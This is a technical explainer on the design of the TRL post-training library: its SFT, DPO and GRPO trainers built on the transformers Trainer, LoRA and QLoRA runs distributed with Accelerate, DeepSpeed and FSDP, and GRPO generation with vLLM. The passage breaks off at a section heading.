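# TRL's software design and its integrations with transformers, PEFT, Accelerate and vLLM

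## How TRL's trainers extend the transformers Trainer

TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning) is an open-source Python library for post-training language models. Hugging Face, a company that runs a large public repository of models and datasets, develops it. Hugging Face announced version 1.0 in the post *TRL v1.0* on March 31, 2026. By then, the first commit was more than six years old, and the library implemented over 75 training methods and had about 3 million downloads a month.

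A language model's initial training on large text corpora produces a base model, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. Post-training then trains the base model to follow instructions or solve problems. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) groups the optimization methods into supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify. TRL has a trainer class for each group. SFTTrainer does supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses. DPOTrainer does Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. GRPOTrainer does Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to one prompt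 and the trainer scores them against each other.

TRL relies on other libraries for much of what these methods need. The transformers library supplies the models, the tokenizers and the `Trainer` class, which runs the training loop. PEFT adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices used alongside frozen weights. Accelerate distributes a run across several GPUs, and vLLM generates text quickly. TRL supplies the data preparation, the losses and the reward handling. Hugging Face's package page for *TRL* 1.11 describes each trainer as a "light wrapper" around the transformers `Trainer`. That description fits `SFTTrainer` well, but `GRPOTrainer` less so.

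TRL's trainers extend `Trainer` by subclassing it. `Trainer` runs a fixed loop that calls methods such as `get_train_dataloader` and `compute_loss` at set points. A subclass can replace one of these methods by defining another with the same name, and it keeps the rest. Hugging Face's *Subclassing Trainer methods* recommends subclassing to change what the loop computes, and using a callback (a function that the loop runs at events such as the end of a step) to change timing.

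### A supervised run

This script fine-tunes a small Qwen model on a set of conversations:

```python
from datasets import load_dataset
from trl import SFTConfig, SFTTrainer

args = SFTConfig(
    output_dir="qwen-sft",
    learning_rate=2e-5,
    save_steps=500,
    max_length=1024,
)
trainer = SFTTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B",
    args=args,
    train_dataset=load_dataset("trl-lib/Capybara", split="train"),
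)
trainer.train()
```

`SFTConfig` extends `TrainingArguments`, the settings class of transformers, so one object holds the options from both libraries. The learning rate and the checkpoint interval are `TrainingArguments` fields, and TRL adds `max_length`, the number of tokens at which the trainer cuts off an example.

The constructor performs most of the steps specific to SFT. It first loads the model and its tokenizer by name. Each Capybara example is a list of messages with roles, so the trainer applies the model's chat template, which joins the messages into one text with markers around each speaker's turn. It then converts the text into token IDs and cuts off any beyond `max_length`.

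A data collator then assembles single examples into batches. It pads the sequences to a common length and attaches labels, which are a copy of the token numbers with −100 wherever a position should not count. PyTorch's cross-entropy function skips those positions. Over the N positions that remain, the loss is

```
loss = −(1/N) · Σ log p(token_t | earlier tokens)
```

A transformers model computes the loss when it receives labels, and Trainer's default `compute_loss` only reads it from the model's output. As of TRL 1.0, SFTTrainer calls that default and adds a few metrics.

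Once the script calls `trainer.train()`, it runs almost entirely on code inherited from `Trainer`. By default, `Trainer` creates an AdamW optimizer and a schedule that lowers the learning rate linearly after any warmup. It also accumulates gradients, saves checkpoints and resumes from them, sends metrics to an experiment tracker and runs the callbacks.

### Paired data and a new loss

DPO cannot use the default loss, because no single correct text exists for the model to copy. Each example holds a prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. The DPO collator stacks the chosen responses on top of the rejected ones, so that a single forward pass covers both, and the trainer splits the output afterwards. It passes no labels. From the model's raw scores it works out the log-probability of each whole response, and it does the same with the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting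 model. With π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, the loss is

```
s(y) = log π(y | prompt) − log π_ref(y | prompt)
loss = −log σ( β · [ s(chosen) − s(rejected) ] )
```

where σ is the logistic function. On the first step the two models are identical, both scores are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, whatever the data. It falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response more strongly than the reference model does. A larger β lets a smaller shift satisfy the loss and so keeps the model closer to its starting point. (The shortened code in Hugging Face's subclassing guide multiplies only the chosen score by β. The DPO loss multiplies the difference.)

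DPOTrainer defines its own data handling and `compute_loss`. The optimizer, checkpointing and training loop are the same as in SFTTrainer.

### The order of calls in a GRPO step

GRPO needs only prompts as data. During training, the model generates completions for those prompts, and reward functions score them. A reward function can be another model or Python code, such as a check that a mathematical answer is right. The transformers training loop has no stage for generation or scoring, so TRL does both in `_prepare_inputs`, a method that normally moves a batch onto the GPU.

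In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source file from around version 1.0, the calls run in this order:

1. `get_train_dataloader` (overridden) supplies a batch of prompts large enough for several training steps, with each prompt repeated once per completion.
2. `training_step` (overridden) starts a timer and hands over to the parent class's `training_step`.
3. The parent calls `_prepare_inputs` (overridden). If a new round of generation is due, this method calls `_generate_and_score_completions`; otherwise it returns the next slice of completions already in memory.
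4. `_generate` tokenizes the prompts and produces the completions, with vLLM or with the generation code in transformers.
5. Where the settings require it, the trainer computes the log-probabilities of those completions under the current model and the reference model.
6. `_calculate_rewards` runs the reward functions and gathers the results from all GPUs. The trainer converts them into advantages.
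7. The parent calls `compute_loss` (overridden), which runs the model over prompts and completions again, this time with gradients.
8. The parent runs the backward pass. Once enough batches have accumulated, the inherited loop updates the weights.

The file also overrides `log` to add GRPO's metrics and `_save_checkpoint` to write a model card. Both then call the parent methods. It overrides `prediction_step` as well, because the inherited version expects labels during evaluation and GRPO has none.

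The advantage in step 6 gives the method its name. For a group of completions to the same prompt, with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)
```

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.58, so the right answers get an advantage of about +0.87 and the wrong ones about −0.87. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The trainer logs how often this happens.

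The loss multiplies each advantage by the ratio of a token's probability under the current model to its probability when the model generated it. Clipping limits how much this ratio can affect an update. An optional term, weighted by a coefficient β, penalizes distance from the reference model. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation for version 1.6, β is zero by default, in which case GRPOTrainer doesn't load a reference model.

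Step 1 exists because generation is slow. A completion of 512 tokens takes about 512 sequential forward passes, whereas a training step takes one. With a batch of 4 and `steps_per_generation` set to 8, the dataloader fetches 32 prompt entries together. Hugging Face reports an eightfold saving, which refers to the number of generation rounds. The model still generates the same number of completions, so the time saved depends on how efficiently the GPU processes 32 sequences at once.

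Generating completions for several steps at once can leave some of them out of date before they are used. A comment in the source gives an example with two GPUs, three completions per GPU in each batch and two completions per prompt. One round of generation over four steps then covers 12 prompts and 24 completions. If the weights change every two steps, the model that generated the completions is one update out of date when the trainer uses the second half of them. The trainer detects this mismatch from the settings and stores the older model's log-probabilities, which it needs to compute the ratio in the loss.

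Reusing the transformers training loop also has drawbacks. TRL's `get_train_dataloader` is a copy of the transformers method with one line changed. `Trainer` also rescales the loss in a way that does not suit every GRPO variant, and it skips the rescaling only when the user supplies a custom loss function. GRPOTrainer therefore passes a string in place of the function, which a code comment calls "a bit hacky". Several of the overridden methods, including `_prepare_inputs`, start with an underscore, which marks them as private, and the transformers developers reserve the right to change private methods without notice. Hugging Face maintains both libraries, so the risk is smaller than for an outside project.

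### The loop that users once wrote

TRL's early reinforcement learning class asked much more of its users. `PPOTrainer` implemented Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older algorithm from which GRPO descends, and through version 0.11 a typical script looked like this in outline:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLMWithValueHead.from_pretrained("gpt2")
ppo_trainer = PPOTrainer(config, model, ref_model, tokenizer, dataset=dataset)

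for batch in ppo_trainer.dataloader:
    queries = batch["input_ids"]
    responses = ppo_trainer.generate(queries, return_prompt=False)
    rewards = [score(q, r) for q, r in zip(queries, responses)]
    ppo_trainer.step(queries, responses, rewards)
```

The value head is a small extra layer that estimates how much reward is still to come at each token. PPO uses this estimate to judge whether a response turned out better than expected, while GRPO uses the group average. A call to `step()` computed the PPO loss on one batch and updated the weights. Users managed generation, scoring and the schedule for saving in their own scripts. They could put any code between `generate()` and `step()`, which was convenient for experiments. But the class did not extend the transformers Trainer, so users had to write their own checkpointing and resumption or do without them.

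Version 0.12, released in November 2024, replaced this class with a rewrite in which the user calls `train()` once. The rewrite, previously named `PPOv2Trainer`, took the old class's name and extended `Trainer`, but it still had its own training loop. So did the first `RLOOTrainer`, which Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024) introduced as an alternative to PPO that needed roughly 50 to 70% less GPU memory. In a January 2025 comment on TRL's GitHub repository, recorded in Hugging Face's *trl metrics* dataset, a contributor proposed moving generation into a method that `Trainer` already calls. The inherited loop could then handle everything else, and the generation code would be separate from the training code. `GRPOTrainer` takes the same approach but puts generation in a different method.

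Users lost the ability to insert their own code in the middle of the training loop. `GRPOTrainer` restores some of that control through reward functions, tools that the model can call, and an experimental `rollout_func` argument that replaces generation altogether. PPO has become less central to TRL, and the mid-2026 list of trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation marks `PPOTrainer` as experimental.

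### Few abstractions, many copies

All these trainers inherit from the transformers Trainer, and several have more in common. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), for example, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable, and like DPO it compares the model with a reference model. DPOTrainer and KTOTrainer are still independent classes, each with its own collator. In Hugging Face's post on version 1.0, the maintainers give a common class for offline methods as an example of what they avoid. They accept duplicated code where trainers overlap, and even encourage it.

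Their reason is that training methods have kept changing. A learned reward model seemed essential under PPO, but DPO didn't need one, and GRPO used rewards again, often computed by a deterministic check. A class hierarchy built around the original reward model would have become outdated twice.

When a contributor suggested a shared base class for online methods in January 2025, the maintainer Quentin Gallouédec replied, in a thread preserved in Hugging Face's dataset, that the team had tried base trainers several times and found them harder to maintain, develop and debug. He accepted inheritance where two trainers differ by about one method. The maintainers now regret another abstraction, the Judge class, which they added early on to unify the different ways of evaluating model outputs. Hardly anyone used it, because people did not approach evaluation in the way the class assumed. It was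 still in the repository at version 1.0, mostly as legacy code. Hugging Face concludes that the concrete implementations alone would have served users better.

RLOO and GRPO show the policy at its most extreme, with long stretches that match almost line for line. The mathematics explains why. RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) compares each completion with the average reward of the others in its group:

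```
A_i = r_i − mean(r_j for j ≠ i) = G/(G−1) · (r_i − mean(r))
```

This is the GRPO advantage before the division by the standard deviation, apart from a constant factor. In the example with four answers, it gives +0.67 and −0.67. The methods differ in other ways, such as where they apply the penalty for diverging from the reference model, but the surrounding steps are the same. Hugging Face hosts a web page that compares the two source files side by side.

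One drawback of duplicated code is that a bug must be fixed in every copy, and the copies can diverge, as TRL's did. In November 2025, Gallouédec investigated how the trainers set up their models and reported in *Clean up model preparation* (qgallouedec, 2025) that much of the logic was outdated, unnecessary or incorrect, and that it varied between trainers, causing "maintenance headaches". His change standardized the SFT, GRPO and reward-model trainers but left out DPO, which was being rewritten.

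The maintainers say duplication stays manageable as long as they keep the differences between copies minimal, which takes continuing work. In his announcement of version 1.2, qgallouedec listed another round of aligning the KTO code with the DPO code, which was required before KTO could move out of the experimental part of the library. By version 1.11, users could import `KTOTrainer` directly from `trl`.

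The trainers do share some code. GRPOTrainer extends `Trainer` through a thin internal class, `_BaseTrainer`, which holds the code for model cards, and it imports padding and sampling functions from a shared file. There is a good case for keeping separate copies of code that may still diverge between methods, such as the DPO and KTO losses. The case is much weaker for the code that loads and prepares a model, which hardly depends on the training method. The 2025 investigation found the drift in this code.

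## A LoRA fine-tuning run, from the command line to several GPUs

The `trl` command lets users start a training run without writing a Python script. The example below uses eight GPUs to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023 and which has about 6.7 billion parameters. It uses this older model because the attention matrices are 4096 by 4096, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

```bash
trl sft \
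  --model_name_or_path meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-hf \
  --dtype bfloat16 \
  --use_peft --lora_r 16 --lora_alpha 32 \
  --lora_target_modules q_proj v_proj \
  --learning_rate 2.0e-4 \
  --dataset_name trl-lib/Capybara \
  --output_dir llama-2-7b-lora \
  --accelerate_config zero3 \
  --num_processes 8
```

The user can also put these options in a YAML file (`lora_r: 16`, for example) and run `trl sft --config run.yaml`. According to Hugging Face's *Scripts Utilities* for version 1.12, values in the file override the defaults, and command-line flags override the file. The file can also set environment variables and mix several datasets in chosen proportions.

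### From flags to eight processes

Some of these options are for the training script and others are for Accelerate, which launches it. In a copy of the command's source code from August 2025, Hugging Face separates them as follows:

1. `TrlParser` matches the options against three settings classes: `ScriptArguments` for the dataset, `SFTConfig` for the training and `ModelConfig` for the model, LoRA and quantization. It sets aside whatever matches none of them, here `--accelerate_config` and `--num_processes`.
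2. The command looks for a file called `zero3`. If there is none, it looks for a built-in profile of that name, and it stops with an error if that is missing too.
3. It assembles the equivalent of `accelerate launch --config_file zero3.yaml --num_processes 8 sft.py`, followed by all the user's original options, and runs it.
4. Accelerate starts eight copies of `sft.py`. Each copy parses the options again and ignores the ones meant for the launcher.

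In that copy, only `trl sft` passed launch options to Accelerate, while `trl dpo`, `trl grpo` and `trl kto` dropped them. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interfaces (CLIs)*, for version 1.4 (May 2026), gives examples with `--num_processes` for every training command.

The script is short. Hugging Face's `sft.py` from the same month loads the model, tokenizer and dataset, builds an `SFTTrainer`, trains, and saves the result. If the tokenizer has no chat template, as with many base models, the script copies one from Qwen3-0.6B. Users who need something the flags don't offer can copy the file and edit it.

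Version 1.4 has six training commands: `sft`, `dpo`, `grpo`, `kto`, `rloo` and `reward`, which trains a reward model. `trl env` prints the installed library versions for bug reports, and `trl vllm-serve` starts a vLLM generation server. A copy of the documentation that Mintlify hosted in April 2026 also lists `trl skills`, which manages TRL's agent skills. By September 2026, Hugging Face's *Speeding Up Training* gave vLLM's own command for starting the server.

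### The adapter

With `--use_peft`, the script builds a LoRA configuration and passes it to `SFTTrainer` as `peft_config`. The trainer then has PEFT wrap the model. The adapter for each selected weight matrix W consists of two small matrices, A and B. The layer behaves as if its weights were

```
W' = W + (α/r) · B·A
```

where r is the rank and α a scaling constant. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, A has 16 rows of 4096 numbers and B has 4096 rows of 16. Together they hold 131,072 trained parameters, against 16.8 million in W, or 0.78%. B starts at zero, so the wrapped model initially gives the same output as the original.

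The command above adapts the query and value matrices in each of Llama 2's 32 layers. That makes 64 matrices and about 8.4 million trained parameters, or 0.12% of the model. Adapting every linear layer inside the transformer blocks would raise the number of trained parameters to about 40 million, or 0.6%. At the end, the trainer saves only the adapter, which takes tens of megabytes instead of the whole model's 13 GB or so. The user can load the adapter on top of the base model or merge it into the base model's weights.

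Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*, written when version 0.25.1 was the latest release, lists defaults of 16 for the rank and 32 for α, so the scaling factor α/r is 2. It describes an α of twice the rank as typical, but most of its example commands use rank 32 with α 16, a factor of 0.5. Copying one of those commands therefore gives a quarter of the default scaling.

Hugging Face also recommends a learning rate about ten times the one for full fine-tuning, which for SFT means 2e-4 instead of 2e-5. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* for version 1.12 suggests roughly 1e-4. The stated reason is that LoRA trains far fewer parameters. This can't be the whole explanation, because doubling the rank doubles the number of trained parameters, yet the recommended factor stays at ten.

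The command-line flags cover only LoRA and its close variants. Other PEFT methods, such as prompt tuning (which trains a few artificial tokens placed before the input), require the user to write Python and pass a different `peft_config`.

### Switching the adapter off

DPO uses a reference model, as does GRPO when its β is above zero, but SFT does not. In full fine-tuning, the reference model is a second copy of the weights, about 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision. LoRA makes this copy unnecessary because the original weights stay in memory unchanged. The trainer can compute the reference log-probabilities by switching the adapter off for one forward pass, so that each layer uses W alone. It then switches the adapter back on and runs the batch again with gradients. The extra pass takes time, but a separate reference model would need it too.

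Switching off the adapter to get the DPO reference model works when training starts with a fresh adapter. If a user continues training an adapter from an earlier SFT run, switching it off gives the original base model, but DPO should measure distance from the SFT model. The reference then needs a frozen copy of the earlier adapter, which takes up only megabytes.

### Four-bit base weights

Adding `--load_in_4bit` turns the run into QLoRA. The bitsandbytes library stores the weights of the linear layers in 4 bits each, usually in the NF4 format, whose 16 possible values are spaced to suit normally distributed weights. Each small block of weights shares a scaling constant. For each multiplication, bitsandbytes converts the weights it needs back to a 16-bit format, then discards the converted copy. The adapter stays in higher precision because the optimizer's updates are too small for 4 bits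 to record. The embeddings, normalization layers and output layer also stay in higher precision.

The scaling constants add about half a bit per weight. An option called double quantization compresses these constants, which Hugging Face says saves about 0.4 bits per weight, or 0.35 GB on a 7-billion-parameter model.

The same guide estimates that QLoRA needs up to four times less memory than ordinary LoRA. The base weights do shrink by that much, from 16 bits to 4, but activations do not shrink. The guide also describes fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama on a single consumer GPU. At half a byte each, those weights take 35 GB, so on a consumer card with 24 or 32 GB, some of them must stay in CPU memory.

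### What the Accelerate file decides

The name `zero3` in the command stands for a file roughly like this:

```yaml
distributed_type: DEEPSPEED
deepspeed_config:
  zero_stage: 3
mixed_precision: bf16
num_machines: 1
num_processes: 8
```

It sets the number of machines and processes, the library that divides the work, what that library splits across the GPUs, and the numerical precision. According to Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation*, users can also pass these settings by hand, as the command does with `--num_processes`. The built-in profiles in TRL 1.4 are `single_gpu`, `multi_gpu`, `zero1`, `zero2`, `zero3`, `fsdp1` and `fsdp2`.

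The training script contains none of this. Accelerate starts one process per GPU and passes settings to each one through environment variables. Inside each process, the transformers `Trainer` passes the model, optimizer and dataloader to Accelerate, which wraps them for the chosen method. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* therefore tells users to change only the config file when they move to DeepSpeed.

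The results can still change with the file, because the number of GPUs affects the batch size. Hugging Face's *Distributing Training* (July 2026) gives the formula:

```
batch size = batch per GPU × number of GPUs × gradient accumulation steps
```

One GPU with a batch of 4 and 8 accumulation steps processes 32 examples per update, and so do eight GPUs with a batch of 4 each and no accumulation. A user who moves from one GPU to eight without changing the per-GPU batch or the accumulation steps gets 256 examples per update and an eighth as many updates.

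### The memory sum

Mixed-precision training with the AdamW optimizer usually takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of AdamW's two running averages. For 7 billion parameters, that is 112 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU can hold.

ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer), part of the DeepSpeed library, removes the duplication that arises when every GPU keeps all of this. Stage 1 divides the optimizer's 12 bytes among the GPUs, stage 2 also divides the gradients, and stage 3 also divides the weights. The table gives the result for eight GPUs, without activations:

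| Training set-up | Memory per GPU |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, no splitting | 112 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, ZeRO-1 | 38.5 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, ZeRO-2 | 26.3 GB |
| Full fine-tuning, ZeRO-3 | 14 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit base weights, no splitting | 14.1 GB |
| LoRA, 16-bit base weights, ZeRO-3 | 1.8 GB |
| QLoRA, 4-bit base weights, no splitting | 3.6 GB |

In the QLoRA row, the base weights account for 3.5 GB, but Llama 2 needs closer to 4 GB because the embeddings and the output layer stay in 16 bits. Mintlify's *deepspeed integration* gives an eightfold memory reduction for stage 2, which is the limit for a very large number of GPUs. With eight GPUs, the reduction is a little over fourfold.

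The example run does not need ZeRO-3 on 80 GB cards. The `multi_gpu` profile would keep a full 14 GB copy of the weights on each GPU and avoid the communication ZeRO-3 requires. ZeRO-3 is useful for full fine-tuning or for a much larger base model.

The `--dtype bfloat16` flag also saves memory. When a user gives `SFTTrainer` 1.12 a model name but no data type, it loads the weights in 32-bit precision, so a frozen 7-billion-parameter base would take 28 GB.

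The 16-byte rule does not fit every run. In Hugging Face's *Training Beyond 1M Tokens* (September 2026), Qwen3-4B and its optimizer take 22 GB, whereas the rule gives 64 GB. The lower figure would be about right if the weights and both AdamW averages were stored in 16 bits. At that precision, very small updates can be lost to rounding.

### DeepSpeed and FSDP

FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel) is PyTorch's version of the same idea. Under FSDP or ZeRO-3, each GPU stores a fraction of every layer. Before a layer runs, the GPUs exchange their pieces so that each briefly holds the whole layer, and they free the memory afterwards. FSDP also has a mode that splits only gradients and optimizer states, like ZeRO-2, and both FSDP and ZeRO can move data to CPU memory. For a run like the one above, a user can switch to FSDP by replacing `zero3` with `fsdp2` and changing nothing else.

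The choice matters more for long sequences, where activations outgrow the weights and the GPUs have to divide a single sequence among themselves. TRL uses a different method with each library:

| | FSDP2 | DeepSpeed |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Ring attention | Ulysses |
| What the GPUs divide | Tokens | Attention heads, during attention |
| Largest group | No fixed limit | Number of key-value heads |
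| Attention code | PyTorch's built-in attention only | Built-in or FlashAttention |
| Minimum versions | Accelerate 1.11 | Accelerate 1.12, DeepSpeed 0.18.1 |

Hugging Face recommends Ulysses for sequences up to about 500,000 tokens on fast connections, because it exchanges less data, and ring attention for longer sequences or slower networks. On one machine, Hugging Face measured the time for a ring attention step on 131,000 tokens as 34.6 seconds with two GPUs, 17.8 with four and 9.5 with eight. In the same guide, it trains Qwen3-8B on sequences of about a million tokens with eight H100 GPUs, at 380 seconds per sequence.

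Several combinations fail or have restrictions:

- ZeRO-3 can run out of memory in methods that generate text during training, such as GRPO, because it gathers the weights on a single GPU for generation. Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage* for version 1.7 offers a workaround rather than a fix: `ds3_gather_for_generation=False` avoids the gathering but can slow generation down.
- Ring attention does not work with packing, which puts several short examples into one sequence. The July 2026 documentation recommended using them together, but the September guide reports that TRL raises an error. The restriction comes from the attention code, which cannot apply the mask that keeps packed examples apart.
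- Ring attention also excludes models with sliding-window or chunked attention. As of September 2026 these included GPT-OSS, Gemma 3 and 4, and Qwen3.5 and later.
- FSDP's activation checkpointing and the trainer's gradient checkpointing do the same job, and users cannot turn on both. TRL's trainers enable gradient checkpointing by default, so a config file that turns on FSDP's version requires `gradient_checkpointing=False`.

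The last three apply to SFT as well. None of them affects the example run, which uses ZeRO-3 and does not generate text.

### Logits and kernels

Splitting weights across GPUs doesn't reduce the large amount of memory taken by the logits, the model's raw scores for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the sequence. With a sequence of 4,096 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, about the size that Qwen models use, the logits take 4,096 × 150,000 × 4 bytes in 32-bit precision, or about 2.5 GB. Their gradient takes another 2.5 GB. Llama 2's vocabulary has only 32,000 entries, so the logits in the example run take about 0.5 GB at the same sequence length.

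Liger Kernel, a library of GPU routines from LinkedIn, avoids storing the whole table of logits. Its fused loss combines the output layer with the cross-entropy calculation and works through the tokens in chunks. For each chunk it computes the logits, the loss and the gradients, then keeps the loss and gradients and reuses the memory that held the logits. The result is exact because the loss is a sum over tokens, and each token's term depends only on its own row of logits. The `--use_liger_kernel` flag turns on this loss and faster versions of other layers.

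LinkedIn's *Liger Kernel* reports 20% higher throughput and 60% less memory, and TRL's documentation repeats both figures. LinkedIn measured them on full training of LLaMA 3 8B with a batch size of 8, 16-bit precision, AdamW, gradient checkpointing and the first version of FSDP on eight A100 GPUs. In that test, the standard Hugging Face model ran out of memory at a context of 4,000 tokens, while the Liger version reached 16,000. Other examples from LinkedIn show smaller gains, such as 15% higher throughput and 40% less memory with the same model and ZeRO-3 on eight A100s. A LoRA run on Llama 2 would probably save less than 60%, since its vocabulary is a quarter the size of LLaMA 3's.

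As of version 1.7, TRL's `SFTTrainer` also computes the loss in chunks by default. With chunks of 256 tokens and the 150,000-word vocabulary, each chunk's logits take about 0.15 GB. On Qwen3-1.7B, Hugging Face measured about 30% lower peak memory on one GPU and up to 50% lower with FSDP2 on four GPUs, with little change in speed. Liger's published gains are relative to the older, unchunked loss, so they overstate the gain over TRL's current default.

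In version 1.7, however, the chunked loss did not support PEFT, so a LoRA run still needed Liger to avoid storing the logits. The chunked loss does not work with Liger, and in version 1.12 turning on Liger makes the trainer fall back to the plain loss setting.

FlashAttention, the best known of the optimized attention kernels, computes attention without storing the full table of scores between tokens, but compiling it can take a long time. As of September 2026, TRL users can load a compiled version from Hugging Face's model repository by setting `attn_implementation` to `kernels-community/flash-attn2`.

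### The limit on scale

Hugging Face's March 2026 comparison of post-training libraries lists TRL as supporting training across several machines with DeepSpeed or FSDP, but without native tensor parallelism. Tensor parallelism splits the computation inside each layer across GPUs, so no GPU ever holds the full layer. The same table lists veRL, a reinforcement learning library, as supporting Megatron, NVIDIA's framework for very large models, and as tested at 671 billion parameters.

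At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs about 10.7 TB, or at least 134 cards with 80 GB each. ZeRO-3 and FSDP could spread that much data over enough GPUs, but they rebuild every layer on every GPU at each step, so all the weights repeatedly move over the network. Each GPU also processes its own sequence, so a run on 1,000 GPUs has a batch of at least 1,000 unless groups of GPUs share sequences. Tensor parallelism relaxes both constraints but needs very fast connections within each group. A 7-billion-parameter run loses little without it. veRL offers the extra scale but is more complicated to install, and the comparison rates this infrastructure burden as very high.

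Since March, TRL's documentation has added more about training on longer sequences than about training larger models. The million-token guide is from September. Hugging Face's *Examples* from the same month lists configuration files for ZeRO, FSDP and context parallelism, but none for tensor parallelism. Accelerate's config format has a field for tensor parallelism, `tp_size`, which the July examples leave at 1. In March, Hugging Face also named expert parallelism as a goal, which places different parts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, and many of the largest open models are of this type.

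## A GRPO run that generates with vLLM

A GRPO step cannot train on completions until the model has generated them, and generation often takes longer than training. Each token requires a forward pass, which reads all the model's weights from GPU memory. For a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, that means reading 14 GB, which takes an H100 GPU about 4 milliseconds, so a 512-token completion takes at least 2 seconds. Reasoning models generate much longer completions. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, generating a batch of 32,000-token completions with a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours, while the training GPUs sit idle.

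Reading the weights takes the same time for one sequence as for fifty, so generation is most efficient with many sequences in progress at once. The `generate` method in transformers runs a batch until its longest completion ends. If seven completions stop after 500 tokens and the eighth after 4,000, the GPU spends most of the run on a single completion. vLLM instead reschedules after every token, replacing finished completions with waiting prompts.

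Memory also limits how many sequences can run together. For every token so far, each attention layer keeps a key vector and a value vector in the KV cache. In Llama 2 7B these take 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes, or about 0.5 MB per token and 2.1 GB for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Software that stores each sequence's cache in one continuous stretch of memory may have to reserve the full 2.1 GB, even if the model stops after 500 tokens. vLLM's PagedAttention divides the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory, as an operating system does with virtual memory. It allocates a block only when a sequence needs it, so more sequences fit on the GPU.

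### Server mode

In server mode, vLLM runs as a separate process on its own GPUs. Hugging Face's *vLLM Integration*, from late July 2026, divides a machine with eight GPUs in half:

```bash
CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=0,1,2,3 trl vllm-serve \
  --tensor-parallel-size 4 --model Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B

CUDA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=4,5,6,7 accelerate launch train.py
```

The training script sets `use_vllm=True` and `vllm_mode="server"` in its `GRPOConfig`. One step with 8 prompts and 2 completions per prompt then runs as follows:

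1. The trainer sends the prompts to the server over HTTP.
2. vLLM generates 16 completions, with each layer of the model split across its four GPUs.
3. The server returns the token IDs and the log-probability of each token.
4. The reward functions score the completions, and the trainer computes the loss and updates the weights on GPUs 4 to 7.
5. The trainer calls `update_named_param` for each weight tensor. HTTP carries the tensor's name, type and shape, and NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, copies the numbers themselves.

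The last step is the weight sync. The server has its own copy of the model and never trains it, so without a sync it would keep generating from the original weights. Each sync moves 14 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model.

If the two processes share a GPU, NCCL fails. TRL releases after 0.19.1 detect this and stop with an error. With ZeRO-3, the trainer has to gather the split weights before it can send them, so the `ds3_gather_for_generation=False` workaround does not work with vLLM.

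Server mode extends to several machines. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hugging Face gives an example with 32 GPUs on four machines for training and a fifth machine with eight GPUs for vLLM. (In the documentation from just after version 1.6, the launch script passes the server's address as `--server_ip`, but the training script expects `--vllm_server_host`, so users have to change one of them.)

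The main drawback is idle hardware. The training GPUs wait during generation, and the vLLM GPUs wait during training.

### Colocate mode

TRL 0.18.0 added colocate mode in 2025, and by July 2026 it was the default. In this mode, each training process runs a vLLM engine within the same process and on the same GPU, alternating between generation and training. The trainer calls the engine as an ordinary Python object, so it doesn't need a separate server or HTTP requests.

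A model too large for its share of one GPU can use tensor parallelism. With eight GPUs and `vllm_tensor_parallel_size=2`, the trainer pairs GPUs 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7. Each pair holds one copy of the model for generation, with half of every layer on each GPU. If each GPU has four prompts, the two GPUs in a pair first exchange prompts so that both have all eight, then generate the completions together. Each GPU keeps the completions for its own four prompts. The process on each GPU samples the tokens, so the trainer gives both processes in a pair the same random seed. With different seeds, they could choose different tokens, and the two halves of the model would then process different texts.

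The engine keeps the KV cache and its own copy of the weights on the same GPU as the trainer's weights. As of version 1.6, `vllm_gpu_memory_utilization` limits the engine to 30% of the GPU's memory by default, or 24 GB on an 80 GB card, compared with 90% for a dedicated server.

vLLM's sleep mode frees the engine's memory while the trainer updates the model. It has two levels:

- Level 1 moves the weights to CPU memory and clears the KV cache.
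- Level 2 discards both.

Level 2 suits GRPO better because the weights change after every update, so a saved copy would be out of date. TRL used level 1 at first, but *Switch to sleep level=2 and split wake-ups in GRPO and RLOO trainers* (xxrjun, 2025) changed this in October 2025, after version 0.24. In a test of vLLM alone with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the change removed about 15.5 GB of copying from GPU to CPU and the same amount in the other direction, which is roughly the size of the model. It also split waking into two stages, so the engine takes back memory for the weights and loads the new ones before it takes back memory for the KV cache, which lowers peak memory use.

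After level 2 sleep, the vLLM engine has no usable weights until the trainer supplies them. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, TRL 0.26.0 included a fix that reloads the weights when vLLM wakes. Sleep mode was still off by default in TRL 1.6 because waking the engine adds a delay.

### The colocation experiments

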